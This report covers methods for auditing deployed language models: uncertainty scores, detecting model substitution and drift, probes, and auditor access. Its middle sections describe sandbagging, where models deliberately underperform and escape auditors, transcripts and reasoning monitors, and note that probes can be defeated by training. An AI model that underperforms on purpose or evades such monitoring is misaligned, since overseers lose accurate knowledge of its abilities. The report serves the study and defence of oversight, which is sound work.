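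Repeated sampling misses self-consistent errors, but a second model can catch them if it gives a different answer. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score from text alone. They measure how much more similar a model's answers are to each other than to other models' answers, then add this to the usual measure of disagreement between samples. With five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, the combined score ranked answers better than sampling one model. Disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when a model's own samples agreed.

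Song tested a similar idea on 30 longer pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30, according to the run logs. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Opus 4.6.

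## Can an auditor tell which model is answering, and whether it answers candidly?

All these methods assume that one model answers every request, and that it answers an auditor as it would anyone else. If a tenth of requests go to a second model, a set of ten samples has about a 65% chance of including at least one answer from that model (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the advertised model always answers "Canberra" and the second always answers "Sydney", an auditor who takes enough samples would find 90% agreement and conclude that a single model was slightly unsure, even though neither model was unsure.

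### How the model behind a name can change

Some model substitutions are public. DeepSeek planned to answer requests for V4 Pro with the cheaper V4.1 Flash from 14 September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). A customer's code would keep working, but the customer would be using a calibration curve fitted to V4 Pro on a different model.

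Routing can also depend on the question. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. It notifies the user, and the API's reply includes the name of the model that ran. An auditor should save that name with every answer, because a test on sensitive subjects may otherwise mix answers from two models unnoticed. OpenRouter also allows compressed versions of models by default, according to the same report. These store each weight with fewer bits, which cuts costs but can change the answers.

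Other changes are accidental. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

Many products also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may not see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added in April 2026 that told its coding tool to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed the change. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt.

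Caching is a particular problem for repeated sampling. A provider that uses semantic caching returns a stored answer when a new request resembles an old one. An auditor who receives ten identical answers may therefore have sampled the model only once.

An unchanged model can respond differently to identical requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation in responses to server load, because the number of requests in a batch can change the order of addition and shift the logits slightly. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions, as *The Unseen Variable* reports. With a fixed order of addition, all 1,000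 completions were the same.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. At temperature 1, the intended randomness of sampling usually affects the output much more than rounding does.

### Comparing two sets of answers

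An auditor can test whether an API gives the same distribution of answers as a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that needs only text from the API.

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Sample about ten continuations per prompt from the API at temperature 1, and the same number from the trusted copy. Each is up to 50 tokens long.
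3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions where the tokens match.
4. Compute D = (average matches within the trusted sample) + (average matches within the API sample) − 2 × (average matches between the two).
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute D. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, report a difference.

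For a one-token answer, suppose the trusted copy returns "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, while the API returns each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from the API, and also for one answer from each. D is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, and it would be 0 if the distributions were the same.

In simulations, the test's median chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model was 77%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few auditors would care about. When Gao and colleagues replaced the whole model, the test detected about three quarters of the swaps within the Llama family and all of the others.

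They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Some differed by as much as another model would. But the test can't show why an endpoint differs. The provider may have compressed the model or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly.

For a closed model, the auditor has no trusted copy. They can compare the API's answers with those it gave last month, which may reveal a change but can't show that the API was serving the advertised model in the first place. (The follow-up questions that Sam and colleagues used to predict errors can also help tell models and system prompts apart.)

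### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider could save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this while allowing for honest differences between providers, such as temperature or a default system prompt. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model on each reply and computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

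Here s is the negative log-probability of each token in the reply, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of s over tokens sampled at that point. Replies from the advertised model should mostly have z close to 0, while a reply from another model may have a much higher z. Unusual settings shift all the z values together, so the method first chooses the temperature at which they add up to about zero. It then counts the replies whose z is still above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more of them than legitimate settings would normally produce.

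An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all replaced Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release of the same size, and in one of them the test never detected the substitution.

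Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also caught nothing at this rate of substitution once their thresholds allowed for the same range of honest settings. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the rank-based test compares one API answer per prompt with about 100 answers from a local copy. If both come from the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank among the local ones.

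These comparisons show that a test designed to catch a complete replacement may miss a partial one. They used adapted versions of the older tests, so they don't show that the originals are useless. Compression is even harder to audit from text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights can be detected depends on the model and the prompt.

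### Tracking changes with one token

If an API returns log-probabilities, an auditor can monitor it at almost no cost. The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 sends the letter "x", requests one output token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability and compares the averages with those from another period.

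Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 to −0.8, −1.0 and −3.4. The absolute changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the test statistic is their mean, 0.3. Shuffling the readings between the two periods shows whether a change this large could easily arise from numerical noise.

The method was tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. AUROC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

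| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 0.67 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two methods overlap, so the log-probability method's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. It was also more sensitive to very small changes, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the text comparison did so only when half the weights were missing. Low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning, was hard for every method to detect.

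Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider could recognize the fixed prompt and return stored values. It also doesn't work on the newest Claude and GPT models, which don't return log-probabilities.

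A change as small as one step of fine-tuning may not noticeably affect accuracy or calibration. An alert is therefore best treated as a reason to rerun a fixed set of graded questions to check whether the earlier results still hold.

### Does the model act on the confidence it states?

Even if the right model is answering, it may state a confidence that it doesn't act on. An auditor can test this by letting the model abstain. If abstaining earns half credit, a model that is 90% sure should answer. If it states 90% but regularly abstains, its behavior implies a lower confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) made a related comparison between stated confidence and abstention. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rated their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In other phases of the experiment, they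 could abstain.

Models usually act in line with their stated confidence. In Kumaran's tests, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, changing the hidden states along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. A model that acts on its stated confidence may therefore still be badly calibrated, so an auditor needs graded answers to check.

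Graded answers can expose exaggerated confidence, but they may not expose a model that answers badly on purpose. Suppose a model could get 80% of the questions right but deliberately gets only 30% right and states 30% confidence in every answer. Its ECE would be 0, so its calibration would give no sign that it could do better.

### Audits of deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The exercise involved the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team, the auditors, had to identify which models were underperforming.

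The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, and the only model they said should be deployed was an underperformer. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

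The models' outputs often misled the auditors. They found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of the model that underperformed most widely, while some harmless models made mistakes that looked deliberate. One of the models they wrongly flagged was functionally identical to a small model they already knew to be harmless. New prompts raised some harmless models' scores by more than they raised the score of the model that underperformed most widely. In an easier trial round, the auditors had done better, catching one of two underperformers from transcripts and raising no false alarms.

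Probes gave better evidence, but not reliably. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model's hidden states when it was told to play an honest character from its hidden states when told to play a dishonest one. Scores were clearly higher on the model that underperformed widely, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. The probe failed on the other underperformer, though the auditors noticed something was wrong because the probe's score didn't rise when they told the model to do badly. Harmless writing habits also raised the probes' scores. One harmless model looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations.

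Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. It restored the performance of both underperforming models, although the auditors only had time to try it on the first, and the researchers confirmed the second result afterwards. But the training also raised some harmless models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

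The exercise involved one team of auditors and very few models, so its results don't establish general detection rates. The rules also rewarded high stated certainty, which may have made the auditors' judgments more extreme. Both underperforming models had learned directly to do badly, and a model that reasons its way to underperforming might be easier or harder to catch. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also miss some underperformance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work in which frontier models underperformed without being caught by such monitors 16% to 36% of the time.

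### Which methods depend on cooperation?

Stated confidence depends most on the model's candor, because the model writes the number itself. Sampling and token probabilities depend on candor less directly, but a model trained to give a particular wrong answer could give that answer every time with high probability. A second model can still flag the answer as wrong, but it can't show that the first model could have answered correctly.

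Some checks on a model's identity need the provider's help. Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the proofs take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters. 商傳媒 reports calls for hardware to sign each reply with a record of the model, its weights, their precision and the system prompt. An auditor could use such a record to identify the model, but not to tell whether it answered candidly.

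Probes require the provider to share the weights, and they can still be wrong if the model doesn't answer candidly. If a model underperforms while the auditor collects training answers, some answers labeled wrong will be to questions the model could have answered correctly. A probe fitted on honest answers may also fail on a model trained differently, because the pattern it learned may no longer correlate with errors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes for deception vary between models and generalize poorly from one kind of deception to another.

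Taylor and colleagues' results may even overstate how well probes work, because the rules barred the first team from training its models to defeat probes, which earlier work had shown can succeed. An auditor who receives weights should therefore test each probe on the model in question, including when the model is told to do badly, and check that the public API serves the same weights.

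## What can an auditor conclude at each level of access?

An auditor can measure a deployed model's error rate without seeing inside the model. Explaining an error, or showing that the model lacks some piece of knowledge, takes more access and may not be possible even with the weights. The table covers six claims an auditor might make, on the assumption that the provider serves the model it advertises.

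| Claim | Text-only access | Log-probability access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a defined set of questions | Yes | Yes, no better | Yes, no better |
| Calibration of stated confidence | Yes | Yes, no better | Yes, no better |
| A usable warning signal for single answers | Often, from samples or a second model | Often, and more cheaply | Usually the best signal, given graded answers from the same task |
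| The model has some knowledge | Yes, if it answers correctly too often to be guessing | Also if it only ranks the right answer above wrong ones | Also if only a probe does, though with more doubt |
| The model lacks some knowledge | No, only a limit on how often the answer appears | No, but the limit can be much lower | Not proof, but stronger evidence if probes and fine-tuning also fail |
| Cause of an error | Sometimes, by changing the prompt | Sometimes, with finer measurements | Partly, by changing hidden states |

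An auditor needs graded answers to measure a system's error rate and calibration. Hidden states don't help, because both measures describe the system's outputs. Access to hidden states matters more for a signal that warns of likely errors, although a probe often outperforms a good alternative by 0.05 AUROC or less.

With text alone, an auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause of an error. If the model answers correctly once the question is clarified, the original question was probably ambiguous. If the model gets an open question wrong but reliably picks the right option from a list, it probably has the fact and failed to recall it. With the weights, the auditor can also copy hidden states from one prompt to another, as Kumaran and colleagues did to study stated confidence, and see which states change the answer.

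To find out how a model learned a false fact, an auditor needs the training data as well as the API or internal activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes this as outside-the-box access, meaning access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system.

### One audit in numbers

Suppose an auditor draws 500 questions at random from those that a hospital's staff have asked a model, and the model answers 400 of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is

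1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.035,

so the accuracy on such questions is probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 questions. More questions wouldn't correct a biased grader, however. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the true accuracy is about 84%, which is already outside the interval.

If the model's average stated confidence is 93% and its accuracy is 80%, it is overconfident by 13 points, far more than chance would explain. Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to measure. With ten bins of 50 answers, the accuracy in a typical bin has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured ECE of about 0.04.

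Suppose the auditor also has a warning score with an AUROC of 0.75. The 400 right and 100 wrong answers make 40,000 pairs, but the pairs reuse the same 100 wrong answers, so they contain much less information than 40,000 independent pairs would. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.025 and an interval from about 0.70 to 0.80.

A second method with an AUROC of 0.77 on the same answers may be no better. If *r* is the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of their difference is

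0.025 × √(2(1 − *r*)).

The difference of 0.02 has a margin of 0.05 when *r* = 0.5 and 0.03 when *r* = 0.8. Shrinking the margin to 0.02 would take about 3,000 questions when *r* = 0.5 and about 1,200 when *r* = 0.8, so an auditor with 500 questions should choose between such methods on cost.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from drawing 500 questions out of a larger set of the same kind. Suppose 400 of the questions were about hospital procedures, with 360 answered correctly, and 100 were about drug doses, with 40 answered correctly. A pharmacy that asks only about doses would get an accuracy near 40%, rather than the 80% measured on all 500 questions. The warning score might fail there too. If it simply flags every question about doses, its AUROC is 0.75 on the 500 questions but 0.5, no better than chance, on the pharmacy's.

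An auditor who samples questions at random from real use knows which questions the result covers. If the auditor picks questions by hand or takes them from a public benchmark, the interval may not apply to any questions that users ask. The result also applies only to the model and settings used during the audit.

### The burden of proof

The same data can lead to opposite verdicts, depending on what the auditor presumes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 22%, and the hospital's model has an observed error rate of 20%, with an interval from 16.5% to 23.5%. Because the interval includes 22%, the data don't show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. The model therefore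 passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

The presumption also affects how much access a provider has reason to offer. A provider that passes unless someone proves otherwise benefits from sharing little, while one that fails by default has a reason to supply more evidence. Cen and Alur show that a rule can easily leave the presumption unstated. Their example is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which calls for "statistically significant" bias audits without saying what is presumed, even though a statistically significant result can only reject a presumption, not confirm it.

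They also warn about repeated testing. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, on a model that complies with every rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Presence is easier to show than absence

An auditor can show that a model has some knowledge by getting a few correct answers that would be hard to guess. A model guessing independently on five four-option questions about a fact would get them all right only about once in a thousand tries. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system's other responses without further assumptions. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, found answers that a probe ranked first even though the model never produced them in 1,000 samples.

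An auditor can conclude more by putting an upper limit on how often the answer appears than by trying to show that it never does. As with repeated samples, if 299 prompts drawn at random from a certain kind all fail to produce the answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that prompts of that kind produce it at most 1% of the time.

Log-probabilities can lower the limit with few queries. If an API lists the 20 most probable tokens and the last has a probability of 0.0001, every token missing from the list has at most that probability. Reaching the same limit by sampling would take about 30,000 failures in a row. The limit applies only to the next token, though, so a model that usually opens with "The answer is" could still give the fact a few words later.

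White-box access gives an auditor stronger evidence that a model lacks some behavior or knowledge, but not proof. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the hidden states, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of unbiased replies. But an auditor can try only some classifiers, and an untried one might succeed. Fine-tuning a model to test whether it knows a fact has a different weakness, because a model that produces the fact afterward may have learned it from the training.

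Claims of absence are also central to safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but acknowledges as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. This caution is appropriate because tests can make a claim of absence more probable but can't prove it.

### Is text-only access enough?

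Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter, so they may miss rare failures and deliberately planted ones. With access to the weights, the auditor can search for failures more efficiently by using gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its developer tried to suppress.

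An auditor using only an API also can't tell which component produced a reply. A refusal, for example, may come from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

Cen and Alur ask which kinds of access let an auditor conclude anything definite about the system people use. Training data and training procedures reveal less than one might expect, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. An architecture without its weights has the same problem, but queries to the trained model avoid it. Cen and Alur compare querying the model to crash-testing a car, and having access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well.

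They also say that a single text-based test works unchanged on many systems, even after a developer changes the architecture, and that it is cheap enough to repeat, can cover situations that haven't yet arisen, and exposes few trade secrets. They conclude that auditors should always get at least this much access.

The two positions are compatible because query access can be the minimum an audit needs without being sufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or practices, and they suggest adding log-probabilities or other information when a claim requires it. Casper and colleagues recommend more access when an audit needs more scrutiny, and want auditors to disclose what access they had. The two groups disagree mainly about how often an audit needs more than queries.

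For factual errors, later evidence mostly supports Cen and Alur. Much of the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* concerns attacks, in which the auditor searches for the worst possible input. Gradients help greatly with this search, but not with estimating how often a model gets ordinary questions wrong. Even for detecting individual errors, Liu and colleagues' text-only classifier matched their white-box classifier on average across question-answering datasets, though not on MMLU.

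On deliberate concealment, the evidence supports Casper and colleagues over Cen and Alur. A model may underperform on tests, and a provider may route some requests to a different model, so Cen and Alur's claim that the results of a text-only audit are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice is too strong. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, training the models worked better than transcripts, prompts or probes. Casper and colleagues' case for fine-tuning access therefore looks stronger than their case for reading hidden states, at least with current probes.

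Auditors who have a model's weights still need to query the public service, because the weights alone don't show what the service does with its system prompt, filters and routing. For an audit of a deployed model, it therefore makes sense to use deeper access alongside ordinary API access, not instead of it.

### What outside evaluators get

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes rules on access. Signing it is one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models.

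Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), this isn't required when a model is already proven comparably safe or when the developer can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) and the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations.

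With activations, an evaluator could train probes, and with logits they could use every method based on token probabilities. As written, the rules provide far more access than any commercial API. But the word "adequate" leaves room for disagreement, and the Code of Practice covers systemic risk, not everyday factual errors. The chapter also exempts lighter-touch evaluations, which developers run throughout a model's life, from the appendix that contains these rules. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requesting access to the models.

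Access varies more in actual evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, internal materials and written answers, and interviewed staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

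Documents alone may not convince an auditor. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence would not have persuaded METR by itself, but later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, helped persuade it.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided documents and access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that public APIs withhold. The companies couldn't veto the final report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims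 that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was a smaller exercise that relied only on the company's internal version of its latest risk report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, which made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

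By then, Anthropic had begun to offer much more. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

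The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe some of what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning.

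Greater access also doesn't resolve disagreements about what the evidence means. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Factual accuracy is easier to audit in this respect, since graders can usually compare an answer with a reference.

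### Between an API and the weights

A provider can let an auditor use hidden states without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. The auditor's code runs on the provider's computers, and the auditor receives only the results. In a version called a flexible query API, the auditor first develops the code on a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs it on the real ones.

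This would suit probes well. The auditor could write and test the code on an open model. The provider would then run it on a few hundred graded answers to fit a new probe, since a probe's weights are specific to one model's hidden states, and return only a score for each new answer. In Srey and colleagues' tests, that many graded answers gave most of the benefit.

Scores can still leak information. Before conversion to a probability, a linear probe's score for a hidden state h is

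s = w·h + b.

If h has 4,096 numbers and the auditor can choose w and b freely, then 4,096 suitably different probes on one prompt let the auditor solve for h exactly. Converting the score s to a probability *p* doesn't prevent this, because log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) recovers s. The provider could limit the number of probes per prompt and round the scores, which would hardly affect an AUROC.

It isn't always obvious whether an output is dangerous to share. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights is probably safe, but products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process for adjudicating disputes when the developer objects to a specific request.

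The auditor, meanwhile, has to trust that the scores are real. A provider could make a probe look better by having a stronger model grade the answers and adjusting the scores to match. Keeping the correct answers secret helps only if the provider can't work them out. The auditor can also submit a third probe whose weights are the sum of two others. If all three have b = 0, then

(w₁ + w₂)·h = w₁·h + w₂·h,

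so the third score must equal the sum of the other two, apart from rounding. Scores invented separately for each probe would fail this check, but scores computed from a different model's hidden states would pass. The auditor would also have to check that the model behind the scores is the one the public uses, for example by comparing samples of text from both.

Running the test on the provider's computers also shows the provider the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss protecting evaluators as well as the developer's data when evaluations run remotely.

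Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, as METR's team now does. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. On-site auditors can follow up unexpected results and may be able to fine-tune the model, which a service that returns only scores doesn't allow. But they depend on the company for their tools and working conditions, and confidentiality rules limit what they can publish.

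Outside auditors could leak secrets, but contracts and professional rules can reduce the risk, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be the greater risk for some secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

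More simply, providers could turn on log-probabilities, temperature control and prefilling for approved auditors only. This would support most of the better untrained error-detection methods without revealing hidden states directly. It would carry some risk of copying, which providers could reduce by limiting the number of requests. Providers would also know which requests came from auditors and could treat them differently, so auditors should send some of the same questions from an ordinary account and compare the answers.
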